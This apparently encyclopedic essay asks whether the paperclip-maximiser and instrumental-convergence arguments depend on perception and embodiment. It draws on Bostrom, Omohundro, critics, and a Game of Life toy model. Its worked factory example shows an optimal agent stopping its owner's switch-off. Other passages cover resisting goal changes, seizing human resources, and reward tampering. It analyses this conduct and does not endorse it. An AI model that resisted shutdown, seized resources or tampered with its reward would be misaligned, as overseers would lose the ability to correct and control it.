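# Does the paperclip maximiser argument depend on senses and a body?

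## The paperclip argument and what it assumes about senses and bodies

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to argue that a very capable machine could be dangerous without malice on anyone's part. Paperclips are harmless, but a machine trying to make as many as it could would have reason to gather resources, protect itself and push people aside. It would have much the same reasons if its goal were diamonds or digits of pi. The people who developed the argument wrote rather little about cameras or robot arms, though readers tend to picture the machine with both.

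### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first uses it to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, might have no goal except manufacturing paperclips, and would resist any attempt to give it another. Later in the paper, he uses the example to describe an engineering accident, in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the goal system and the machine starts converting the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

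The general argument for expecting such behaviour came a few years later. Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, gives the example of a chess robot. Nobody programs the robot to avoid being switched off, but it can't play chess without power, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard and it acts to prevent it. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro's argument does not depend on what the goal is, or on whether the builders used neural networks or theorem provers.

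Bostrom (2012) called the idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues only because it helps with its final goal. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom thought "drive" an unhelpful word because it suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

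The thesis ends differently in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted in a summary from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, it refers to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The summary does not explain the new word "situated", which roboticists can use in a demanding sense. In *Introduction to AI Robotics*, Murphy (2019) denies that ordinary factory robots are situated agents because they neither sense the world nor reason about it. On that reading, the 2014 wording would limit the thesis to agents with senses. On a weaker reading, a situated agent merely has a particular place in the world and a boundary with the rest of it, and may or may not be able to see. The 2012 version does not raise this problem. Intelligence there means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and does not include perception.

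### The argument in five steps

1. Final goal: the agent has a final goal, which could be almost anything, and more can nearly always be done for it.
2. World model: the agent has something it uses to predict the results of its possible actions.
3. Choice: the agent takes the action whose predicted result is best for the goal.
4. Shared instrumental goals: for most final goals, the best course of action runs through the same few intermediate aims.
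5. Conflict with people: people can interfere with those aims, and they occupy and consist of useful resources, so a powerful enough agent displaces them unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

The claim about final goals rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system as long as it has at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions. For some instrumental goals, this world model must also include the agent itself. According to Arbital's reference article *Instrumental convergence*, an agent will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that more computing power helps it achieve its goals.

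The choice step is the simplest. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine by it, as an agent whose output is always the action that, so far as it believes, leads to the most paperclips. In Arbital's notation the agent picks the policy π that maximises

E[U | π],

where U is the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome (here, the number of paperclips), and E is the average over outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each of them is if it follows π. The agent's beliefs enter through E, wherever they came from.

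The step about shared instrumental goals is harder to establish than it first looks, because the agent takes the best action and not just a helpful one. Arbital illustrates this with a trip to San Francisco. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you there, but so would a $400 ticket from another seller, so the expensive ticket's usefulness does not show that a sensible traveller would buy it. To show that agents converge on a strategy, one has to argue that no strategy of a different kind does better. That is implausible for "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", but plausible for something as broad as "acquire resources", since it is hard to think of a way to make the most paperclips that involves declining matter and energy.

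Bostrom remarks in a note to *The Superintelligent Will* that people might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. One objection is that a superintelligence would simply leave Earth, since space holds far more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) answer in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that having plenty of resources elsewhere is no reason to pass up those on Earth. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. An agent indifferent to people would leave this energy alone only if taking it used more resources than it yielded.

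### The five instrumental goals

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five, under slightly grander names ("goal-content integrity", "technological perfection").

| Instrumental goal | Why it serves almost any final goal |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal. |
| Keeping one's goal unchanged | A future self with a different goal would work for something else. |
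| Improving one's thinking | Better reasoning and better information lead to better choices. |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent is after. |
| Resources | Nearly every project uses matter, energy, space and time. |

All five reasons have exceptions, and Bostrom gives many of them. An agent might change its goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The reasons also depend less on having a body than the word "self-preservation" suggests. Software can move between machines and make exact copies of itself, so Bostrom thinks the survival of one physical object need not matter much to it. He considers keeping the goal in a sense more fundamental than staying alive.

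Gaining information counts as improving one's thinking. In the standard formal treatment, the value of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. In that treatment, the value is never negative, and it is zero if the information could not affect a decision. An agent that wants information therefore has a reason to want senses if it lacks them. The desire for information is also part of Bostrom's explanation of why a modest goal might not keep an agent modest. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources after making them, in order to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. To check, it would have to observe the paperclips.

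Several philosophers doubt that the argument can move so quickly from what is useful to an agent to what makes the agent dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue them, and, much more strongly, that it will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a good objection to applying the argument to any machine with many values. It has less force against the paperclip maximiser, which is stipulated to have only one value. That stipulation also makes the paperclip maximiser a poor guide to what anyone will actually build.

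Other critics question the list of goals itself. Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* looks for biases that instrumental rationality alone would produce in an agent's choices. It reports a bias towards preserving desires, but none towards the other four goals in the table. It also reports biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping later choices open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but questions how much it predicts, since one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, like the one in the paperclip story.

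### Four things that "senses and a body" runs together

None of these critics bases the case on whether the machine can see or touch anything. The issue is easy to miss because the usual textbook picture presents perceiving and acting together. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) draw an agent connected to its environment by sensors on one side and effectors on the other. At least four separate things are involved, and an agent can have some without the others.

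An *input channel* is any route by which information about the world reaches an agent while it runs, such as a camera or a stream of text. Information the builders put in beforehand is part of the world model instead.

The *world model* is what the agent uses to predict the results of its possible actions. Its accuracy is separate from whether the agent has an input channel. For example, someone who knows their own kitchen can find the kettle without seeing it, while a tourist who can see clearly may fail to find the station.

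An *actuator* is any means by which an agent's output changes the world, so it need not be an arm. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a superintelligence on an isolated computer that can interact with the rest of the world only through a text interface, and suspects that it could persuade its handlers to release it. That machine has no robot body, but text is its input channel and, if somebody reads its output, also its actuator.

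An agent can also be *a physical part of the world*, meaning that it runs on matter that other things in the world can damage, alter or switch off. This is true of every real computer, but theorists often leave it out of their models. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, has senses but is not part of the world it plans for. Theorists call an agent that is part of that world an embedded agent.

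A machine can have a body without external senses. The traditional factory robot that Murphy describes has powerful actuators and does fast, precise work with no external sensing. This works because engineers fix the workspace and present each part in the correct position, and because the robot's movements are programmed in advance. The robot has no world model of its own. Adding one good enough to predict the effects of its movements would make it a *blind agent*, an agent that has a world model and actuators but no input channel.

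Separating these four makes it easier to see what the familiar examples assume. In an essay on Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems, the chess robot has reason to break into other computers if it "learns about the internet". It needs an input channel to learn this while running, but it would not need to learn it if its builders had described the internet in its world model. An article in Scientific American describes a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch because it cannot fetch anything if it is dead. The robot needs an actuator that can affect the switch, and the switch must be able to stop the robot. The robot must also know both of these facts, and the example leaves open how it came to know them.

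### Acting with and without looking

An ordinary toaster heats the bread for two minutes and stops, whether the slice went in fresh or frozen. It follows an *open-loop plan*, which is a list of actions fixed in advance and carried out without checking the results. A cook who grills the same slice and takes it out when it browns follows a *closed-loop policy*, a rule for choosing each action based on what the cook has observed so far.

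An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. A closed-loop policy is a function that takes the observations so far and returns the next action. Every open-loop plan is therefore also a policy, but one that returns the same actions whatever the observations are. A blind agent can choose only open-loop plans, because it can't apply a rule such as "if the bread is brown, stop" without knowing whether the bread is brown.

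An open-loop plan can be intelligent. The toaster's plan is short because making toast is simple. A planner with enough computing power could compare every possible sequence of a million actions before taking the first, and the one it chose might include building a second factory in year three and guarding it in year four. Whether the plan worked would depend on how well the planner had predicted those years.

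If an agent loses its input channel, its accurate world model, its actuators or its place as a physical part of the world, it may lose either the reason to pursue an instrumental goal or the means to do so. A machine with no actuators might correctly predict that more steel would mean more paperclips, but be unable to get the steel. A machine that nothing in the world could damage would have no reason to protect itself, even if it had the means. So for each of the four losses, we need to ask which of the five steps fail and which of the five instrumental goals are lost with them.

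## A paperclip maker with no senses in the Game of Life

A short post from 31 October 2010, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, describes a blind agent simple enough to check the argument against in detail. The user cousin_it published it on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The agent is a computer that has a full description of its world and the means to change it, but no input channel. cousin_it called the agent a toy model and claimed no new result. It becomes a paperclip maximiser when given one goal, but cousin_it had not expected that a different goal would lead it to build the senses it lacks.

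### A world simple enough to describe completely

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which has no players, in 1970. Its world is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. The only physics is a rule that updates all the cells together at every step, each according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies.

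A still life is a pattern that stays the same from step to step. The simplest is the block, a 2 by 2 square of live cells. Each of its cells has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell next to it has more than two, so no new cell comes alive. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Some larger patterns, called guns, fire gliders at regular intervals, and gliders that collide can build other patterns. No effect travels faster than one cell per step, which players call the speed of light.

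With enough of these parts, one can build a working computer out of live cells. When the program on cousin_it's computer finishes, it writes its answer to a return-value register, which is a patch of cells. The computer's actuators are something like a pair of guns whose firing depends on the number in the register. The number can have as many digits as the register can hold, so a single answer can encode millions of timed shots and everything they build. This is an extreme open-loop plan, because the program produces one output and then stops.

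The program also holds a description of the board, and the description has to include the computer, because the computer is on the board. This looks impossible. The description is stored in the computer, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. Programmers get round this with a quine, a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from anywhere. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as the material that the instructions work on. In English, it would look like this:

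Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the whole line. In the same way, the computer's description of its world can contain a recipe for reproducing the description, so the description doesn't need to contain a second copy of itself. This method of self-reference is older than computers, and *Machine Self-Reference*, a University of Delaware page, traces it to the logician Stephen Kleene.

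The program does not run the board forward to see what happens. It works from axioms, and a proof checker rejects any faulty reasoning. It looks for a number n for which it can prove a statement of this form:

If the register holds n, the board will end up in a state that meets the goal.

To prove anything like this, the program must assume that the number it returns will appear in the register and set off the guns in the world it is reasoning about. cousin_it calls this link the "coupling axiom". Without it, the program could prove theorems about the board, but it couldn't use them to choose what to return. Once it has a proof, it puts n in the register and halts. The guns fire, and if the description was accurate, the board does what the program proved it would.

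The argument's first three steps all apply to this program, which has a final goal and a world model and chooses the output that best serves the goal. It doesn't need the average in Arbital's formula because it considers only one possible world.

### Emptying the board and filling it

In cousin_it's opening example, the goal is an empty universe, and the only thing on the board to remove is the computer itself. If the guns are flexible enough, some number makes them destroy the whole machine, including themselves. The program finds that number, returns it and halts. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to resist being switched off, but this program's goal gives it a reason to destroy itself, and nothing else in the program favours survival.

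The paperclip example replaces paperclips with a still life such as the block. On a finite board, the program looks for a number that leads to the whole board being stable and holding as many blocks as possible. Suppose the board is 300 cells by 300 and its edges join, so that a glider leaving on the right comes back on the left. A computer able to reason about its whole world would need a far larger board, but the arithmetic would be the same. Two blocks that touch, even at a corner, disrupt each other, so each block needs a gap of one dead cell around it, which neighbouring blocks can share. Each block, together with the gap to its right and below it, takes up a 3 by 3 square, and these squares can't overlap. The board has 90,000 cells, so at most 10,000 blocks fit.

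That number is achievable. If the blocks stand in 100 rows of 100, every live cell has three live neighbours and stays alive, while every dead cell has four and stays dead. This leaves no room for the computer. The computer could not even save a little space by leaving out one block, because the dead cells at the four corners of the hole would then have three live neighbours instead of four, come alive and start destroying the blocks around them.

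If some output leads to the full board, the machine therefore destroys itself. It does so even if the best it can reach is 6,000 blocks, because the goal requires a stable board and a working computer changes from step to step. Gliders from the guns can reach the computer that controls them, because on an otherwise empty board of this size, a glider fired away from the machine returns to its starting point from the other side after 1,200 steps.

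On an infinite board, the number of blocks could grow forever, so cousin_it has the program look for a high rate of production instead. The speed of light in the Game of Life, one cell per step, limits production. After t steps, the machine's effects cover a square at most about 2t cells wide, which holds at most about 4t²/9 blocks, or four million after 3,000 steps. Only finding the number takes cleverness, and cousin_it compares the result in our world to the "energy virus" in a story by Sam Hughes, a threat that is frightening without being clever.

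Some of the five instrumental goals still apply in this model, and others take a different form. The machine takes all the room it can use. Room is the resource that matters, because gliders and guns can produce live cells without using anything up. If the best output involves factories, the program designs them, so it has a use for better technology. Self-preservation is much weaker. The program can do nothing to protect itself while it is thinking, because it has only one output and has not produced it yet. Afterwards it has halted, and whatever the guns have built is more useful to the goal than the computer is. If other creatures lived on the board, they would fare no better than the computer. Their cells would count towards the goal only if they formed blocks, and the program would have proved in advance that the creatures could not stop it.

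### Senses that nobody gave it

In cousin_it's last example, the board is empty apart from the program and one rectangle, which contains a still life. The program has this information but not the still life's pattern. Its goal is to move that pattern 100 cells to the right and change nothing else.

Take a simple case in which the pattern is a single block somewhere in a 10 by 10 rectangle. It could be in any of 81 positions. A volley of gliders meant for one position will probably do the wrong thing if the block is in another, and the program cannot look to see which it is. It has to find one number n for which it can prove:

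For each of the 81 positions, if the block is there and the register holds n, the board will end up with the block 100 cells to the right and nothing else changed.

The guns fire the same way in all 81 cases, so they have to build something that adapts to the block's position. cousin_it expects a device with sensors of some kind, perhaps a very slow spaceship that can "smell" the cell touching its nose and stop or move on accordingly. Or the guns might blast the target to pieces and examine the debris. The device would also have to clear up after itself, since the goal allows no other change. This is risky in the Game of Life, where energy is not conserved and two wrong pieces put together can set off an explosion that spreads at the speed of light.

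The computer is still blind. Its plan is open-loop, as a blind agent's must be, but it is a plan to build something that follows a closed-loop policy. An agent with no input channel can therefore create something that perceives, and make use of it, if its actuators are good enough to build a sensor and its world model is good enough to design one.

The program will not always build senses. In the paperclip example, it already knows the whole board, so a sensor would give it no new information. Even when something is unknown, a method that works in every case can make looking unnecessary. If the goal were to empty the rectangle, the program could use a process that destroys any still life it meets, without finding out which one was there. In both cases the value of information is zero. The program builds senses when different possibilities call for different actions, as they usually will if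 its goal involves dealing with a complicated and partly unknown world.

The device need not be intelligent. A commenter on cousin_it's post noted that the mechanisms in all three examples would probably have no general intelligence of their own. A later LessWrong post, *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, makes a similar point about strategies for controlling the board. Finding such a strategy may take great intelligence, but anyone who has found one can write it directly into the starting pattern, which then needs no optimiser inside it.

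### One decision and a long line of successors

cousin_it was struck that the machine never changes its values in any of these examples, although it is willing to destroy itself or use its own parts as scrap. As long as its description of the world is good, it pursues the goal it was given. cousin_it concluded that keeping an AI's goal stable might depend more on getting the world model and the quining right than on any deep theory of goals.

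Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, objected that the example assumed its own success. He argued that the problem statement rules out brain surgery, because it defines the machine's action as the result of an undisturbed calculation. cousin_it granted that the calculation has to run undisturbed at first, since no AI can do much if a bomb hits it while it is still loading. But its output could be another AI with the same goal and better protection. The original program does not model time, because it picks one number to suit the starting position, but its successor could model time and much else.

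Nesov put this more generally. We can think of any AI as making a single decision, in which it observes nothing and outputs the program to run next. The AI, rather than its human designer, then has to solve the problems of physical protection, learning and self-modification when it writes that program. The paperclip argument still holds fairly well on this view. An agent that makes one decision has no later decisions to defend, but it still has strong reason to write a successor that will defend itself, acquire resources and keep the goal. Four of the five instrumental goals can become the successor's goals, and keeping the goal unchanged becomes the main requirement for writing it.

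Nesov also saw what was wrong with the plan. The AI has to write a successor that is good enough, and its designer has to be sure that it can. If the successor falls slightly short, and so does the one it writes, then by the trillionth step the accumulated mistakes could be fatal. Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose each program in the line has a chance ε of making a ruinous mistake when it writes the next, independently of the others. The chance that n programs in a row avoid one is

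(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a billion and n is a trillion, the line's chance of surviving is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even if ε is one in a trillion, the chance is only about 37 per cent.

cousin_it agreed, but thought that proof would solve the problem in a world with perfectly known physics, since mathematics is still true after a trillion steps. Unknown physics could always turn out to be hostile in exactly the wrong way. Nesov did not accept even the part about known physics. The successors might fill the future with problem-solving machinery that never gets round to a decision. In the paperclip case, each program would build a bigger computer in order to plan better, and no program would ever make a paperclip.

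A program that relies on proof has trouble approving its own successors. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, another LessWrong post, gives a toy version of the problem. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a certain other program as its successor. It wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program that those accept, and so on. A program that accepts no successors wins easily, so the difficulty lies in accepting useful successors without ever accepting a bad one. The natural method is to demand a proof that the successor is trustworthy. However, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system of any real strength cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent therefore has trouble proving that it can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. In *Problems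 of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) tried giving their agents an axiom that future versions using the same proof system can be trusted, but showed that this axiom, though it seems reasonable, is too powerful. The problem affects cousin_it's suggestion that a blind program could hand everything difficult to a better one, but not the machine that fills the board with blocks, because that machine proves facts about gliders and leaves behind nothing that reasons.

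Nesov also argued that an agent interprets whatever it observes using a theory it already has. If that theory differs from ours, the agent will draw different conclusions from the same observations, and no observation can change its basic idea of reality. An input channel therefore helps only an agent that already knows how to interpret the input. Likewise, the device with the nose works because the program that designed it already had the information needed to interpret a live cell under the nose.

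### The dispute of 2012

The model came up again in April 2012, in the LessWrong discussion *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. Stuart Armstrong was gathering material for a paper and asked users for their best arguments for or against the thesis. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist in our universe.

One commenter described a paperclip maximiser much as Yudkowsky defines it. A critic, apparently the user Dmytry, who argues similarly elsewhere in the discussion, challenged the believers to define such a machine properly. The critic argued that real machines have no built-in counter of the world's paperclips. Their goals refer to something inside them, so the obvious thing for them to do is alter it. A machine might put one paperclip in a box lined with mirrors and count it as infinitely many, or it might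 edit its own code. cousin_it replied that the Game of Life computer was a working paperclip maximiser and did not seem to do anything like this.

Another commenter objected that the computer was not a general intelligence, as "it doesn't even take input from its surroundings". cousin_it conceded that saying the computer could build a second AI with senses was unsatisfying, because that left the whole problem to the first AI, and nobody yet understood exactly how an AI should sense and modify itself. Somebody suggested that the second machine could use what it observed to build a third. The commenter replied that the argument for ending up with a paperclip maximiser would then be much weaker.

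This objection is partly right, because each link in such a chain is another chance for the goal to go wrong, as Nesov had argued in reply to the original post. But the lack of input does not make the machine less dangerous. If the program's description is accurate and its guns are good enough, the board fills with blocks whether or not we call the program intelligent. The objector's stronger complaint was that the machine starts with a completely accurate model of its world and then searches for an answer extremely inefficiently, which raises the question of how any real machine could end up in that position.

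The critic repeatedly raised wireheading, which means satisfying the signal or record that stands for a goal instead of the goal itself. The computer's goal is stored in cells, and gliders can change cells, so the critic asked why the program wouldn't fire a glider into its own goal record to make the record count as satisfied.

The answer depends on when the program applies the test. Suppose returning 17 fills the board with 10,000 blocks, while returning 42 leaves three blocks and sends a glider into the goal record, changing it to "no blocks needed". The program compares these outputs before it acts, by the number of blocks each would leave on the board, so 17 ranks higher. The change to the goal record doesn't affect the comparison. cousin_it likened the program to one that looks for a whole number that solves an equation. Such a program won't accept a number just because printing it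 would change the equation. Another commenter pointed out that a good map of the world shows an event and the map's own picture of that event separately, so a goal can refer to one and not the other.

The objection therefore fails against this machine, but it has more force against machines that learn from a score. One commenter cited Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program from around 1980, in which one rule raised its own rating by crediting itself with other rules' findings. Hibbard (2013) describes Ring and Orseau's result that agents driven by a reward signal will choose to tamper with it, and notes that there is no exact parallel for agents without such a signal (*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*). The Game of Life computer receives no reward, and its blindness makes it a more reliable paperclip maximiser in this respect, because it has no incoming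 signal to falsify.

The critic also asked whether the program could tell apart two states of the world that looked the same on its map. If the map shows every cell, there are no such states. A block is a pattern of cells, so the goal can be defined directly in terms of that world's physics. Nobody can do this for paperclips in our world, because no one has a description of it at the most basic level and people might disagree about whether a bent piece of wire counts as a paperclip. The critic was right that this is hard, and the Game of Life example avoids the difficulty.

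Later in the thread, the critic conceded that the machine was possible but denied that it had much to do with AI. The critic's example was a program that simulates molecules, connected to an automated laboratory that would make and release whatever virus the program found. That system might kill everyone and would not wirehead, but the critic thought it would not really want anything in the outside world. The critic compared it to a thermostat, because the user Will Newsome had pointed out that thermostats affect real rooms without wireheading. This concession matters more to the question of senses than the disagreement about wanting does. The system in the example plans entirely inside a simulation, without observing the outside world, and is lethal because somebody gave it an actuator.

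Another objection to the model itself was that the map could not be complete. The computer fills only a small part of its universe and needs many cells to store one fact, so it cannot hold a record of every cell. On the 300 by 300 board, a computer covering a tenth of the area would have 9,000 cells in which to describe 90,000. cousin_it replied that the program can choose a good action by proving theorems about the world, without simulating it. This works if the rest of the board is empty, because "every other cell is dead" is a short description. If the rest is covered in random debris, no short description exists, and the program has to plan for many possible boards at once, as it did for the unknown block.

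The objections that succeed all concern where the machine's knowledge comes from. One commenter argued that an AI that starts out ignorant cannot start with a goal like maximising paperclips, because the goal makes sense only to something that already has a very accurate world model. Wei Dai argued more cautiously that the way an AI is built limits the goals it could have. An uploaded human mind, for example, would have roughly human motives. Dai thought it unsafe to assume that anyone could build a general optimiser that accepts almost any goal. A reply went further, arguing that the danger is realistic only if researchers are reasonably likely to build a paperclip maximiser by accident, which would require them to choose a design in which the goal is a separate, replaceable part.

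cousin_it's machine does have a separate goal, and it has an accurate description of its world because its builder wrote one. The builder could do this because the Game of Life has two rules and the board was nearly empty. In a world like ours, somebody or something would first have to find out what is there, and would need senses to do it, even if the planner that later used the description had none.

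## A planner that knows everything and never looks

Suppose somebody has already found out everything about the planner's world, so the planner starts with a complete and correct model of it. Suppose also that this world is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The Game of Life computer was in this position when it filled the board with blocks, but its world had no off switch and nobody to press one. A small factory is closer to the usual paperclip story, and we can still work out every number.

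### Ten days in a factory

An agent runs a factory for ten days, and its only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist at the end. It can do one thing a day. A day of production makes 100 clips. If the agent spends two days buying machines, each later day of production makes 300. The owner will switch the agent off at the end of day 5 unless the agent has spent a day preventing this. On day 10, if it is still running, it can melt itself down into 500 clips instead of running the factory. The agent knows all of this on the first morning.

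| Plan | Production | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Only produce | 5 days at 100 | 500 |
| Buy machines | 3 days at 300 | 900 |
| Prevent the switch-off | 9 days at 100 | 900 |
| Buy machines and prevent the switch-off | 7 days at 300 | 2,100 |
| Do both, then melt on day 10 | 6 days at 300, plus 500 | 2,300 |

Nobody told the agent to expand or to stay switched on, but the best plan includes both. Either step alone adds 400 clips, while the two together add 1,600, because the agent has more days to use the better machines. With n days of work left, buying machines first yields 300(n − 2) clips and plain production yields 100n, so buying produces more clips only if n is more than three.

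Theorists usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number for how well each step serves the goal. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so a state of the factory has to include the day, the machines bought so far, whether the switch works and whether the agent is running. Every probability in the factory is 0 or 1. A policy gives an action for each state, so an agent following one would normally need to see which state it is in.

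We can find the best policy by working backwards. On day 10, with the new machines, production yields 300 clips and melting yields 500, so the agent melts. From the start of day 9, the agent can therefore make 300 + 500 = 800 clips, and from the start of day 6 it can make 1,700. On day 5, the new machines are in place and the switch still works. Production would yield 300 clips that day and nothing afterwards, while preventing the switch-off would yield nothing that day and 1,700 clips afterwards, so the agent prevents it. The four days before that, two spent buying and two producing, add 600 clips and bring the total to 2,300.

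### Why looking adds nothing

The agent knows the state on day 1, and the policy's action for that state is to buy machines. From the state and the action, its model gives the state on day 2, and the policy gives the next action. The agent can repeat these steps to write down all ten actions before taking the first one: buy, buy, produce, produce, prevent, produce, produce, produce, produce, melt. This is an open-loop plan, and it makes 2,300 clips even if the agent never observes anything.

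The same reasoning works for any deterministic problem with a known start. In the notation of the lecture slides *EE365*, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ),

where x is the state, u is the action and w is a random disturbance. A policy μ picks the action uₜ = μₜ(xₜ). Without the disturbance, x₀ fixes u₀, and the two together fix x₁, which fixes u₁, and so on to the end. Every policy therefore has a matching plan that passes through exactly the same states. Since every plan is also a policy, the best policy and the best plan must do equally well. *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem* (2016) makes the same point about deterministic control problems, where each state depends only on the starting state and the time.

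If the agent is wrong about the starting state, a plan fixed in advance and a controller that looks can give different results. *Dynamic Programming Lecture #2*, another set of slides, has a small example in which a number halves at every step and the controller then adds something to it. One controller always adds ½, while the other looks at the number and adds half of it. They match only if the number starts at 1, as the planner assumed, and then both keep it at 1 forever. If it starts at 2, the first controller takes it through 3/2, 5/4 and 9/8 back towards 1, while the second holds it at 2. If the goal were to keep the number at 1, the controller that doesn't look would do better here, so looking is not always an advantage.

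*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) shows that, for one standard class of control problems, a common feedback rule and the best open-loop plan use the same numerical factors to choose actions. The feedback rule applies them to an estimate of the state based on past observations, while the open-loop plan applies them to an average state calculated in advance. If the starting state is known and nothing is random, the estimate and the average are the same, so the actions are too.

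Roboticists once designed real robots in roughly this way. In *On Seeing Robots*, Mackworth (1993) listed eight assumptions behind the classical approach and called them the "Omniscient Fortune Teller Assumptions". Among them are that the robot knows everything relevant, that it can predict every effect of its actions, that nothing changes unless it acts and that there are no other agents. Under these assumptions, a robot needs perception only to learn the initial state of the world, and can then carry out its plan without sensing anything further. Mackworth was criticising this approach, and pointed out that a robot footballer would face teammates, opponents and a ball whose path nobody can predict exactly.

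The factory agent needs fewer assumptions than Mackworth's robot. It shares its world with an owner who acts unprompted, but this makes no difference because the agent can predict the owner as reliably as it predicts the machines.

### Means and insurance

A commenter in an online discussion of instrumental convergence thought that complete knowledge counted against the idea. In a deterministic world that it fully understands, a paperclip maximiser knows its goal and what will happen, and will readily turn itself into paperclips if that is best. The commenter thought part of the usual case for instrumental goals depends on uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know which of two goals it has, or which methods will work, has reason to get whatever helps in either case, but an agent without these doubts lacks that reason. The commenter accepted that knowledge can also give an agent instrumental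 goals, as when it discovers that more computing time would help with everything it does.

Like the Game of Life computer, the factory agent turns itself into paperclips, but only on the last day, after it has bought machines and stopped its owner from switching it off. It still wants to acquire machines and avoid being switched off because knowing everything removes only one of its two kinds of reason for wanting these things.

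An agent pursues something as a *means* if it will use that thing in the plan it carries out. The new machines are a means, since they make 1,800 of the 2,300 clips. An agent pursues something as *insurance* if it only might need it. Keeping options open is a kind of insurance, because the agent gives something up now to have a choice that could become valuable once it learns more. An agent that already knows everything it could learn doesn't need insurance, so it has no reason to keep its options open.

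Suppose the factory agent could spend a day building a backup that would take over if the machines broke down. If no breakdown is coming, the agent makes 2,000 clips with the backup and 2,300 without it. If the machines are certain to fail at the end of day 5, it makes 2,000 clips with the backup and 1,100 without it, so it builds the backup as a means of making clips, like the machines. An agent that knows the future always gives a breakdown a probability of 0 or 1. An agent that gave it a probability p would expect 2,300 − 1,200p clips without the backup, and would build it if p were above one quarter.

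When the agent acts against its owner also depends on how certain it is of the owner's plans. It can prevent the switch-off on any of the first five days and still make 2,300 clips, as long as it buys the machines on the earliest days that remain. An agent that thought the owner might come early would act on day 1, but one that knows the owner's plans can wait until day 5. If the owner were never going to touch the switch, an all-knowing agent would have no reason to prevent a switch-off. More generally, such an agent has no reason to act against people merely because they might get in its way, though it may still want the materials they are made of.

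Perfect knowledge affects Bostrom's five goals differently. Resources and better technology are still worth having, in exactly the amounts the plan will use. For a maximiser with a long future, that could be everything within reach. But Bostrom's agent with a target of 32 paperclips would not need to check its count, so it could stop once it had made them.

The agent would preserve itself only as long as it could make more paperclips by running than by being melted down into them. It would block a change to its goal only if it knew the change was coming. Even that change might do no harm if the agent had already turned its plan into a fixed sequence of actions, since the sequence would continue whatever happened to the goal. The agent would then have reason to protect the sequence.

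Perfect knowledge weakens the case for improving one's own thinking the most, because an agent that knows everything has no use for new information. It also has no use for better reasoning if it has already found the best plan, but a perfect model does not guarantee that it has. The rules of chess are a perfect model of chess, and a program that knows them still plays better with more computing time. An agent with perfect knowledge but limited computing power could therefore want more computers as much as any other agent, so the objection works fully only against an agent that has no planning left to do.

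### Power across many goals

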